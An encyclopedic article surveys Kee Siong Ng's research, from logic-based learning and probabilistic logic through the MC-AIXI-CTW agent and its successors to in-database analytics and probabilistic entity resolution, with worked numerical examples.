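# Kee Siong Ng: From Logic-Based Learning to Financial Intelligence and AI Safety

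## Career and early work on learning in logic

Kee Siong Ng is a computer scientist and associate professor in the Software Innovation Institute at the Australian National University (ANU). Ng first researched programs that learn readable rules in formal logic, then worked on a computable approximation of AIXI, an idealised learning agent. Later, during years in government and industry, Ng worked on analysing very large databases and on technology that lets organisations compute on data without showing each other their records. *A/Prof Kee Siong Ng* lists AGI safety among Ng's current interests. This field studies how to prevent harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to pursue goals across a wide range of environments. In December 2024, Ng described a recent change of mind about the field's importance.

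### Career

Ng earned a doctorate from ANU with the thesis *Learning Comprehensible Theories from Structured Data*, dated April 2005 and revised that October. In the acknowledgements, Ng thanks John Lloyd, a computer scientist at ANU, for supervision over the previous five years, and Alex Smola and Gunnar Rätsch for an introduction to statistical machine learning.

After the doctorate, Ng worked at National ICT Australia (NICTA), an information technology research centre that the Australian Government funded, partly through the Australian Research Council. *Probabilistic reasoning in a classical logic* (Ng and Lloyd, 2008) lists Ng as a member of NICTA's Making Sense of Data Group. By July 2010, Ng was affiliated with ANU and Medicare Australia, the agency that then administered the country's public health insurance, according to the title page of *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*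 (2010), by Veness, Ng and colleagues. Two years later, Ng was at EMC Greenplum, which supplied databases that spread their work over many machines, and still had an ANU affiliation. The title pages show Ng's affiliations when each paper came out, but not when each job began or ended.

The public record is thinner for Ng's years at AUSTRAC, the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre, which is Australia's financial intelligence unit and anti-money-laundering regulator. Ng's ANU staff page lists a 2017 Australia Day award from AUSTRAC's chief executive but no job title at the agency. It also lists $8.7 million in research and development funding, which came with the expansion of the Fintel Alliance (AUSTRAC's partnership with banks, other financial businesses and law enforcement) in the 2019 federal budget. ANU made Ng a Translational Fellow in 2018. The other entries are an honourable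 mention for the IJCAI-JAIR best paper award in 2014, a prize in artificial intelligence research, and three cheques for $2.56 from Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who pays that sum to readers who find mistakes in his books.

Two ideas from machine learning matter for most of Ng's later work. One is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns from rewards which actions to choose. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. Veness and colleagues define the general problem as collecting as much reward as possible from an environment that the agent does not know at first.

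A Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of many models, weighting each model by its prior plausibility and by how well it has predicted so far. Suppose two weather models start with equal weight, and one gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The mixture then gives rain a probability of 0.6. If it rains, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, in proportion to the probabilities the two models gave to rain.

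### Writing a molecule as a term

Machine learning usually describes each example as a fixed-length row of numbers. This suits molecules badly, because they differ in their number of atoms, the order in which a chemist lists the atoms is arbitrary, and much of what matters is which atoms are bonded to which. Lloyd instead described examples in higher-order logic, a formal language in which functions and properties can themselves be arguments and be quantified over. Lloyd's *Learning comprehensible theories from structured data*, a tutorial with the same title as Ng's thesis, presents the language as a way to represent complex individuals and to state hypotheses about them, so the representation was largely Lloyd's. Ng's thesis addressed the less developed learning side, including which algorithms to use, how hard the resulting search is, and how many examples a learner needs.

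Every expression in the logic has a type. There are types for integers and truth values, and for any two types there is a type for the functions from one to the other. A property of integers is a function that takes an integer and returns true or false. A set of integers is also such a function, so the set {2, 3} returns true for 2 and 3 and false for every other integer. Applying the set to a number tests whether the number belongs to it. One can build lists, tuples (fixed-length records), trees and graphs from these pieces, and nest them in each other as deeply as needed.

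A molecule is then a graph, i.e. a set of numbered atoms together with a set of labelled bonds. In the notation of the thesis, water would be

({(1, O), (2, H), (3, H)}, {(⟨1, 2⟩, S), (⟨1, 3⟩, S)})

where ⟨1, 2⟩ is an unordered pair of atoms and S marks a single bond. A molecule with 29 atoms takes the same form and merely has longer sets.

### From properties to a readable rule

The learner also needs candidate properties, which it builds by composing simpler functions that Ng and Lloyd call transformations. One transformation maps a molecule to its set of atoms. Another takes a property and a set, and counts the members of the set that have the property. A third checks whether a number is greater than zero. With "is bromine" as the property, the three combine to form "contains at least one bromine atom", which is false of water. The logic has to be higher-order because the counting step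 takes a property as an argument.

Composing properties without limits would produce far too many candidates, so the user writes a small grammar, called a predicate rewrite system, that determines which properties the learner may build. Every derivation starts from a property called top, which is true of everything, and replaces occurrences of top with something more specific. Users can build their knowledge of the domain into this grammar. For example, a chemist who suspects that bonds between carbon and chlorine matter can write a grammar that generates properties about them.

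Ng used decision trees to choose among the candidate properties. To test a property, the learner splits the training examples into those that have it and those that don't, then labels each group with its majority class. It prefers the property that misclassifies the fewest examples, and it can split a group again if the group is still mixed. Ng implemented the method in Alkemy, a program of about 20,000 lines of C++.

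The running example in the thesis is a puzzle by Ryszard Michalski, an early researcher in machine learning. Five trains travel east and five travel west, and the task is to find a rule that tells them apart. Ng represents a train as a list of carriages and a carriage as a tuple of six properties: shape, length, number of wheels, open or closed, roof, and load. One carriage of the first eastbound train is

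(Rectangular, Short, 2, Closed, Peaked, (Triangle, 1))

which describes a short closed carriage with a peaked roof and one triangle as its load. Ng guesses that the rule has the form "some carriage satisfies up to three conditions". The grammar allows 39 conditions on a carriage, counting the empty one. Choosing three of them, in any order and with repetition, gives 10,660 combinations, and top itself makes 10,661 candidates.

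The derivation starts from top, which all ten trains satisfy, and one step leads to "some carriage is short". Both the first eastbound train and the first westbound train satisfy this condition. They also both satisfy "some carriage is closed", because the westbound train has a long closed carriage followed by a short open one. The conditions distinguish the two trains only when they must apply to the same carriage, and the rule that Alkemy returned for all ten was, in Ng's paraphrase, "A train is eastbound iff it has a short closed car". A flat table with one column for "has a short carriage" and another for "has a closed carriage" would have given these two trains identical entries.

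In a well-behaved grammar, each step narrows the set of examples that pass, so the learner can skip much of the search. For example, a property that 32 positive and 9 negative examples pass, and that 7 positive and 54 negative examples fail, classifies 32 + 54 = 86 of the 102 correctly. Refining it can only remove examples from the first group, so the best possible refinement would keep all 32 positives and remove all 9 negatives, scoring 32 + 63 = 95. If the learner has already found a property that scores 96, it can drop this one and everything derivable from it.

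Those figures come from Ng's work on musk, a standard benchmark in which a program must predict whether a molecule smells of musk. The data covered 102 molecules, of which 39 were musks. Each molecule was represented as the set of three-dimensional shapes it can adopt, and each shape as 166 measurements. In an early attempt with Lloyd and Xiaobing Wu, the learner ran for about 30 hours on 160 processors and reached an average accuracy of 82.2% on held-out molecules. Calling every molecule a non-musk would score about 62%. Ng later reduced the search so that each run took about five minutes on one desktop machine, with an accuracy of 83.6%, and further refinements raised this to 90%.

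Ng then withdrew the improvements. The refined grammars had used properties found with the help of the whole data set, so the held-out molecules were no longer unseen. The 83.6% was invalid for the same reason, which left only the first, slow result valid. This problem is hard to avoid with such a method because the user tunes the hypothesis language itself. The correct procedure is to craft a new grammar for each split of the data, using only the training part.

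The second chemical test was a public challenge to predict from structure alone whether a compound causes cancer in rodents. Ng used the results for female rats, which covered 351 compounds, 121 of them positive. Over three to four weeks, Ng used Alkemy to propose, loosen and tighten structural patterns. The final list of rules classified 70.9% of the training compounds correctly, against 65.5% for always answering "negative". Of the challenge's 185 test compounds, the rules classified only 28, 24 of them correctly. An accuracy of 86% on 15% of the cases is weak evidence that the rules predict well. Because the rules were readable, Ng could take them to an expert at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who recognised almost all the patterns from the positive compounds as established features of carcinogens and could explain the mechanism behind most of them. The exercise had rediscovered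 known chemistry, and a person had guided each step. Ng presented it as a proof of concept and judged that expert systems were still ahead.

### Escher, Bach and probabilities inside a theory

Lloyd's representation grew out of Escher, a programming language. Escher combined functional programming, in which a program computes a value by applying functions, with logic programming, in which it searches for values that make a statement true. Bach is a later language of the same family, and ANU lists the design and implementation of both languages among Ng's research interests. A Bach program is a set of equations in higher-order logic. The system computes by replacing expressions with equal ones until it reaches an answer.

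Rules about carriages are either true or false of a train, but most knowledge is less certain. Ng and Lloyd argued that classical logic can express degrees of certainty directly, contrary to the common view that one had to extend the logic or attach numbers to its statements from outside. A probability distribution is a function, and higher-order logic already handles functions. Ng, Lloyd and Uther (2009) built a working system on this idea in *Probabilistic modelling, inference and learning using logical theories*. (The journal volume is dated 2008, but the paper appeared in September 2009.) William Uther, who worked at NICTA and the University of New South Wales, also worked with Ng on the later study of logical sentences and on the AIXI approximation.

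The method replaces any function whose value is uncertain with one that returns a probability distribution over the possible values. For example, a function that takes a TV programme and returns whether a user likes it becomes one that returns a distribution over "likes" and "does not like". Most of the computation then uses two operations. The first applies an ordinary function to a distribution, giving a distribution over the results. The second applies an uncertain function to a distribution and sums over the intermediate values.

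Ng and colleagues illustrate this with a program that recommends television. A user asks whether anything good is on ABC around dinner time, and the program assigns probability 0.8 to the 7.30 slot and 0.2 to the 8.30 slot. The TV guide lists *Seinfeld*, a sitcom, at 7.30 and *The Bill*, a drama, at 8.30. The user likes sitcoms with probability 0.9 and dramas with probability 0.2. The probability that the user will like whatever is on at the intended time is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

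In larger problems the sum over intermediate cases grows rapidly, and Bach has equations that rearrange it. Another example involves six people, each of whom may be sick and may be in hospital, and a possible epidemic that would affect them all. Three are known to be in hospital, one is known not to be, and nothing is known about the other two. Calculating the probability of an epidemic by brute force means adding 256 terms for each of the two answers, epidemic and no epidemic. Because the model treats people alike, one can instead do the calculation once for each of the three groups and raise each result to the power of the group's size. This method, called lifted inference, helps whenever a model repeats one structure over many individuals.

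The authors concede that Bach, as a general-purpose system, may do worse than a specialised probabilistic reasoner on any given application.

### When evidence confirms a universal claim

Some uncertainty cannot be expressed in the equations and has to be expressed as a probability on the sentence itself. For example, an observer who has seen n ravens, all black, may want to know how strongly to believe that all ravens are black. Deduction gives no answer, because no finite number of sightings implies the claim. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther, asked how to assign such probabilities to every sentence of a higher-order language at once. Marcus Hutter, also at ANU, originated AIXI.

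Under the standard rules of probability, a logically valid sentence has probability 1, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. These rules leave open how the probability of a claim about all ravens relates to the probabilities of claims about raven 1, raven 2 and so on, so the paper adds two conditions.

The Gaifman condition, after the logician Haim Gaifman, requires the probability of "every x has the property" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n nameable things all have it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), a study of the limits of computable inductive logic, justifies the condition by noting that each sentence is finite but there are infinitely many names, so a limit over longer and longer sentences is the sensible way to extend probabilities to "all" and "some".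 The Cournot condition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, rules out dogmatism by requiring a probability above zero for every sentence that is true in some separating model. Hutter and colleagues use this term for a world in which any two different functions that the language can describe give different results for some argument that the language can also name. They could not require a positive probability for every satisfiable sentence, because some sentences hold only in worlds with unnameable individuals, and the Gaifman condition gives those sentences probability zero.

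With a countable vocabulary, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for evidence to confirm every universal claim that has a separating model, in the sense that belief in the claim tends to 1 as favourable instances accumulate. The proof for a single claim is short. "All ravens are black" implies "the first n ravens are black", so by the definition of conditional probability

P(all black | first n black) = P(all black) / P(first n black)

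and the right-hand side tends to 1 exactly when the denominator falls to the numerator and the numerator is not zero.

Numbers make this concrete. Give "all ravens are black" a prior probability of 0.1. Spread the remaining 0.9 uniformly over the possible shares of black ravens, from none to all. Under the uniform part, n black ravens in a row have probability 1/(n + 1), so

P(all black | first n black) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1)) = (n + 1) / (n + 10)

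After 10 black ravens the value is 11/20, or 0.55, and after 100 it is 101/110, about 0.92. This claim meets both requirements because the denominator falls toward 0.1, the claim's prior, and 0.1 is above zero. The calculation is also a small Bayesian mixture, with one model for the universal law and a family of models for everything else.

Without the lump of 0.1, the uniform prior still raises the probability that the next raven is black, to 11/12 after ten sightings, but the probability that all ravens are black stays at zero however many black ravens appear. Hutter and colleagues discuss a worse prior that seems reasonable, in which every combination of black and non-black ravens is equally likely. With this prior, the next raven is black with probability 1/2 regardless of the evidence, and the observer is always certain that a non-black raven exists. They conclude that a good prior has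 to take account of sentences with "all" and "some" from the start, even for someone who only wants to predict the next raven.

A failure of the Gaifman condition causes a subtler problem. Suppose only half of the 0.1 goes to "all ravens are black", and the other half goes to a world in which every named raven is black but some unnamed raven is not. Observing named ravens cannot distinguish the two, so belief in the universal claim can rise only to 0.5.

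The prior in the worked case meets the requirements for only one hypothesis. It gives probability zero to "every raven except the third is black", which is possible, so no evidence could ever support that sentence. The prior therefore fails the Cournot condition for the language as a whole. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that belief rises quickly. With a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.1, belief in the universal claim reaches about 0.09 after a hundred black ravens, and it takes roughly a thousand to reach one half.

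Hutter and colleagues proved that a prior which meets both conditions for all sentences exists. Their construction picks a separating model for each sentence that has one and gives that model a positive weight. No algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence has a separating model, so nobody can carry out the construction in full. In practice, an agent that starts with stated degrees of belief in n sentences must also first check that those beliefs are consistent, and the general test has 2ⁿ unknowns, or about a thousand for ten sentences and a million for twenty. They identify a tractable class of sentence sets, in which any two sentences either exclude each other or one implies the other, and show that beliefs over such a set extend to the whole language if they satisfy some simple inequalities. When many extensions are possible, they select the one that departs least from the prior.

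Hutter and colleagues also sketch how a reasoning agent would observe birds, form the hypothesis about ravens and act on its degree of belief. They call this agent fictitious because many of its operations are incomputable, and they leave open how to approximate them.

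## Building a computable approximation of AIXI

A few years before the study of logical sentences, Ng, Hutter and Uther had worked on AIXI, another agent that nobody can run as defined. AIXI plans with a Bayesian mixture over all computable environments. With Joel Veness, then at the University of New South Wales and NICTA, and David Silver, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they built MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI and can learn small games from scratch. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives the full account of the program. The five authors did not record who contributed which part.

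### AIXI's equation

At time t, AIXI chooses the action

aₜ = arg max_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜrₜ} … max_{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ_{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ_{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the world. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations (o) and rewards (r). The sum includes only programs whose output matches the agent's observations and rewards so far, followed by one particular future sequence of them. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

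The term in square brackets is the total reward in that future, up to m steps ahead. The alternating maxima and sums, together called expectimax, choose the best action at each of the agent's turns and average over the environment's possible responses.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular one (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Its predictions also converge quickly. If the shortest description of the true environment is K bits long, the expected squared errors sum to at most K ln 2, however long the agent runs. For a 1,000-bit environment, this bound is about 693.

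Computing the last sum requires knowing which programs reproduce the agent's history. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing the next output. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. Running more programs for longer improves the estimate, but nobody can tell how far it is from the true value.

Planning would take a lot of computation even if the environment were known. In a maze with 4 actions and 16 possible observations, planning eight steps ahead requires considering 64⁸ sequences, or about 280 trillion, even without counting rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore replaces both halves of the equation.

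### A mixture over suffix trees

MC-AIXI-CTW uses prediction suffix trees in place of all programs. Such a tree predicts the next bit of a sequence from the most recent bits. For example, a tree might assign a fixed probability to the next bit being 1 if the last bit was 1, but also use the bit before that if the last bit was 0. Each leaf corresponds to a pattern of recent bits, called a context, and stores counts of the zeros and ones that have followed it. After a zeros and b ones, the leaf estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), which is called the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimate.

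The prior again favours simplicity. If D is the maximum depth, a tree M has weight 2^(−Γ(M)), where Γ(M) is its number of nodes minus its number of leaves at depth D. The number of trees grows very fast with depth: there are 2 of depth at most one, 26 of depth at most three and 458,330 of depth at most five. Context tree weighting, a data-compression method by Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens, computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all of them without listing them. It keeps one full tree and gives each node n a weighted probability

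P(n) = ½ KT(n) + ½ P(n0) P(n1)

where KT(n) is the probability that the KT estimate assigns to all the bits seen in context n, and n0 and n1 are the node's two children. At maximum depth, P(n) is simply KT(n). The first half of the formula covers trees that stop at n, and the second covers trees that look one bit further back. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so the work grows in proportion to D.

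Take D = 1 and the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with the first bit serving only as context. There are two possible trees, each with prior weight ½. The tree that ignores context has seen two ones and two zeros, and gives that sequence probability 3/128. The other tree has seen "1, 1" after zeros and "0, 0" after ones, each with probability 3/8, which makes 9/64 together. The root is therefore

P(root) = ½ × 3/128 + ½ × 9/64 = 21/256

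and the tree that uses context now has 6/7 of the weight. It gives the next bit a probability of 5/6 of being 1, while the other tree gives ½. The mixture predicts 1 with probability 6/7 × 5/6 + 1/7 × ½ = 11/14, or about 0.79.

Veness and colleagues adapted the method to an agent in two ways. The program includes the agent's actions in the history as context but does not predict them. It also keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the observation and reward, so it doesn't treat, say, a bit of the reward as a bit of the observation.

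### Searching instead of planning exactly

For the planning half, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. The version in the paper, ρUCT, generalises an existing algorithm called UCT so that it works with any model that predicts from the full history. The search tree alternates between the agent's actions and the environment's replies, and it grows by repeating four steps:

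1. **Selection.** Starting from the present, the search follows promising actions through the tree and samples the environment's replies from the context trees.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a point beyond the current tree, it adds a node there.
3. **Simulation.** From the new node it picks random actions, again sampling the replies, until it reaches the horizon.
4. **Update.** It adds the total reward of this simulated future to the averages of all the nodes it passed through.

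During selection, the search picks the action a with the highest score

V(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C √(log T(h) / T(ha))

where h is the history at that point, V(ha) is the average reward after taking a there, and T counts visits. The smallest and largest possible rewards are α and β, m is the number of steps left, and C sets how much the search explores. Suppose C is 1 and one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 of 100 visits, while another has 0.5 after 10. Their scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action again. With C at 0.1 it would stay with the first.

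The context trees learn from the observations in each simulated future as if they were real, and the program reverses those updates afterward. Learning during the simulation lets the search assign value to actions that only gather information.

### One cycle of the agent

The Tiger problem, a standard test, shows how the parts work together. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. Opening a door gives a reward of 10 for the gold or −100 for the tiger. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After listening twice with the same result, the chance of being right is about 0.97 and the expected reward is about 6.7. A good player therefore listens more than once, but the agent starts without knowing any of these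 rules.

Suppose the agent has just listened and receives the report "left" and a reward of −1. The program shifts the reward to make it non-negative, then encodes the report in 2 bits and the reward in 7 bits. It updates the nine context trees, one for each bit. Starting from the new history, it runs 500 simulations of up to five steps each and compares the average rewards of the three possible first actions.

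Usually the agent takes the best action, but while learning it sometimes acts at random. The probability of a random action starts at 0.99 and is multiplied by 0.9999 each cycle, falling to about 0.36 after 10,000 cycles. The program then adds the chosen action to the history as 2 bits of context, and the environment responds.

AIXI itself doesn't need these random actions, because its long-range planning already accounts for the value of information. The approximation can't plan far enough ahead to do this.

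### Tests

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems. After a learning phase, they turned off random actions and measured the average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the results for eight of the problems, with the resources the agent needed to play optimally or near-optimally on a workstation with two quad-core processors. The last column gives the results when the tree search is replaced with a simpler planner, which tries each first action and follows it with random ones.

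| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Search time (seconds) | Average reward | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
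| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker is a two-player, three-card game that rewards bluffing. The agent played second against an opponent with an optimal strategy, so the best it could average was 1/18, or about 0.056, per round. It reached this average without being told the rules, but needed five million cycles.

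The simpler planner did about as well on most problems. The authors suggested that performance on these modest problems depends more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead. The clear exception was Extended Tiger, in which the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated and must stand up before opening a door.

Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree splits histories into separate states when a statistical test indicates that they lead to different rewards, and Active-LZ predicts with a file-compression method. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in every comparison. The gap was large on biased rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent repeats rock after winning with it. In the shorter conference paper, Veness and colleagues reported that MC-AIXI-CTW played optimally within a million cycles,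 whereas published results showed Active-LZ still below the optimum after 100 million.

The comparison with U-Tree is less certain. No public version existed, so the authors wrote and tuned their own. Its statistical tests were so slow that it could run only 50,000 cycles in two days.

The ninth and largest problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. The agent saw only 16 bits at a time, covering nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, food it could see or smell, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Its play improved with experience and search, but how close it came to the best possible score is unknown.

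### The limits of the guarantee

The theory behind MC-AIXI-CTW covers environments in which the next observation and reward depend only on the last n steps, with fixed probabilities. If the context trees are deep enough for such an environment, the agent's estimates of a policy's future reward converge to the true values. The stronger claim that the agent's long-run reward approaches the optimum also requires that the agent can recover from any mistake. The argument for this claim "isn't completely rigorous", as its authors conceded.

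Outside this class, the guarantee does not hold. The bound on prediction error includes the distance between the true environment and the best available tree, and if this distance grows in proportion to time, the bound allows errors that never shrink. The class is also narrow in practice. In Pac-Man, the trees used only the last 96 bits of history, and each cycle took 26 bits, so the agent's predictions drew on fewer than four past moves. That may be why it wandered in corridors where nothing was in view. Ng and his co-authors thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

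The paper showed that one can build a working agent directly from AIXI's equation, which had been in doubt. It did not show that such an agent could handle large problems.

### Logic inside the agent

The authors had already proposed widening the class by letting the nodes of a context tree test any true-or-false property of the history, not just recent bits. These properties could include the logical ones from Ng's doctoral work, and the efficient weighting would still apply. A property such as "the agent has found a key" can record a fact from any point in the past.

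Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built a computable approximation of AIXI at ANU, described in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). The agent checks which of a list of properties, written in higher-order logic, are true of its history, and uses those truth values as the current state. With D properties, its modified context tree mixes over about 2^(2^D) models in time proportional to D.

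Choosing the properties is difficult because the main experiment began with 1,489. For each possible reward, the method first finds the states and actions after which that reward is likely. It represents these as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests, and removes every property that never changes the outcome. Because the result depends on the order of the tests, the program repeats this on 500 random groups of eight properties and keeps the properties that remain in the diagrams often enough.

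In the main experiment, the agent had to control a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people, linked by 5,451 connections from a real email network. It saw incomplete and unreliable test results. At each step it could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population, or quarantine the best-connected people. Its reward fell by 1 for each person quarantined, 0.5 for each person vaccinated, and a fixed amount for each positive test. Ending the epidemic added 2 per person, or 2,266 in total.

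The new agent improved on this problem, while U-Tree and PARSS, another method that learns states by splitting, did not. It quarantined people at almost every step when vaccines were weak and ended the epidemic quickly, but when vaccines were strong it mostly vaccinated and quarantined occasionally. Its performance declined during training when random forests, a standard selection method, chose the properties.

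The agent also kept paying for a third vaccination that had no effect. None of the 1,489 properties recorded enough about past doses for the agent to learn to avoid this mistake, however much data it had.

### Adding models during a run

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) addressed this by letting a person supply new properties while the agent runs. Each new set of properties becomes a new model, itself a mixture of trees, and the agent must decide how much weight to give it. If the new model started with the first models' initial weight, it would far outweigh models whose weights have shrunk over thousands of predictions. If it inherited the weight of a failed model that it replaced, it might take a long time to have much effect.

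DynamicHedgeAIXI weights a newly added model as if it had so far predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture. Suppose two models start with weight 1 each and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the first reward received. Their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the mixture's prediction was 0.5. A third model added now gets weight 0.5, which is a third of the total. It ranks between the other two until its predictions change that. To act, the agent calculates the expected reward of every action under each model and takes the weighted average.

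The agent's estimates of future reward provably stay close to those of the best sequence of models it receives. The total squared error grows with the number of switches in that sequence but only logarithmically with the number of models. The proof applies only if the environment behaves like one of the supplied models at each step.

In the experiments, a program, not a person, supplied a new model every 4,000 steps and removed the one with the lowest weight. At first only 5% of a new model's properties were useful, and this share rose by five percentage points with each new model. DynamicHedgeAIXI far outperformed U-Tree and PARSS on the epidemic problem and a small taxi problem. It also learned faster than a version in which new models took over the weights of the models they replaced, especially on the taxi problem. On rock-paper-scissors, which needs only two properties, U-Tree was steadier,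 although DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally.

These tests show that the agent can use good advice, but not whether people could provide it. Yang-Zhao and colleagues identified the "huge burden of learning" on the human expert as a key limitation, and suggested automating part of the search for properties.

### AIXI in current research

In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) still described DynamicHedgeAIXI, which two of the three had helped to build, as the "current best direct approximation of AIXI". The word "direct" limits the claim to agents that compute an explicit mixture and plan with it.

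Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter, treat AIXI mainly as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. They cite MC-AIXI-CTW as progress towards practical algorithms but say that scalable ones remain elusive and that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. However, they suggest that training a large neural network to predict a vast range of text can be viewed as a rough approximation of AIXI's universal predictor, to which one would then add planning. They consider it an open question whether today's AI agents plan well enough to fit that description.

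## Data analysis and privacy in government

Ng tested the AIXI agents on small games and simulated epidemics. In industry and government, Ng worked with real records, sometimes billions of them, spread over many machines or divided among organisations that could not simply pool them.

### Statistics inside the database

Statistical packages such as R traditionally load data into one computer's memory. When a table is too large to fit, analysts often take a sample, which can leave out the rare cases they are looking for. Apache MADlib, a free library of statistical methods, instead runs the analysis inside the database, on the machines that already store the data.

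Hellerstein, Ré and colleagues (2012) explain in *The MADlib Analytics Library or MAD Skills, the SQL* that the basic pattern uses three functions. A transition function reads one row and updates a running summary. A merge function combines the summaries from different machines, and a final function turns the combined summary into the answer.

Suppose an analyst wants the line y = bx that best fits three points. One machine stores (1, 2) and (2, 3), and another stores (3, 7). By the least-squares rule, the best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². The first machine computes 8 and 5, the second computes 21 and 9, and the merged totals give

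b = (8 + 21) / (5 + 9) = 29/14 ≈ 2.07

A single machine with all three points would have computed the same answer. Each machine sends only two numbers, however many rows it stores. With more variables, the sums become matrices, but the three functions serve the same purposes.

Hellerstein and colleagues fitted such a regression to 10 million rows with 320 variables. It took 186 seconds with 6 database processes and 46 seconds with 24, so quadrupling the processes made it about four times as fast. Nearly all the data was already in memory, so the test did not measure the time needed to read it from disk.

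Ng explained a harder case, the support vector machine, in a blog post, *In-Database Machine Learning Illustrated* (2017). This classifier can store a weighted list of examples and judge a new case by its similarity to them. The transition function reads one row at a time and changes nothing if the current model classifies the row correctly and with confidence. Otherwise, it shrinks the old weights and adds the row to the list. The result depends on the order of the rows, so models from different machines, unlike sums, cannot be merged exactly. The post's solution is to train a separate model on each machine's random share of the rows and combine the models at the end.

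Ng was a MADlib committer, a developer with permission to change the code, until shortly before that post. The 2012 paper had eleven authors, including Ng and four other Greenplum employees. It describes the university groups' contributions but does not divide Greenplum's share among the five, so it is unclear which parts Ng wrote.

MADlib has since declined. According to board minutes on the Apache Software Foundation's *MADlib* page, this is because Broadcom, which owns Greenplum, closed the database's source code in 2024. In April 2026 the project hoped to recover with help from Cloudberry, an open-source database derived from Greenplum, but it did not send the reports due in July and August.

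### Finding the same person in different records

Before an agency can analyse what a person has done, it must know which records are about that person. Entity resolution means deciding which records in one or more databases refer to the same person or organisation. Comparing every pair is impractical, since 269 million records make about 36 quadrillion pairs. Analysts therefore usually convert records to a standard form and compare only those that share a feature such as a postcode. Standardising can introduce errors because "St" can mean "Street" or "Saint", and comparing only records with the same postcode can miss matches for people who have moved.

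PSig, short for probabilistic signatures, skips the cleaning and searches for fragments of a record that are rare enough to identify one entity. Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Scalable Entity Resolution Using Probabilistic Signatures on Parallel Databases*, which Ng co-wrote. Take three invented records:

1. Maria Lopez, 14 Banksia Street, no phone number
2. Lopez Maria, 14 Banksia St, phone number ending in 417902
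3. Maria Lopez, 9 Harbour Road, phone number ending in 417902

The user chooses which kinds of fragment to extract. One kind might combine two words from the name, in any order, with two consecutive words from the address. Another might combine two words from the name with the last six digits of the phone number. Records 1 and 2 then share "Lopez, Maria, 14 Banksia", and records 2 and 3 share "Lopez, Maria, 417902".

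PSig estimates the probability that a fragment belongs to only one entity from the number k of distinct records that contain it:

P = 1 / (1 + aᵏb)

The settings a and b depend on the data, with a usually above 1 and b below 1. If a is 2 and b is 0.05, a fragment found in two records has a 0.83 probability of being a true signature, and one found in ten records has a probability of 0.02. The name "Maria Lopez" alone might appear in thousands of records, which would make it useless as a signature. When two records share several fragments, PSig treats the fragments as independent and calculates the probability that at least one is a true signature, which is about 0.97 for two fragments with a probability of 0.83 each.

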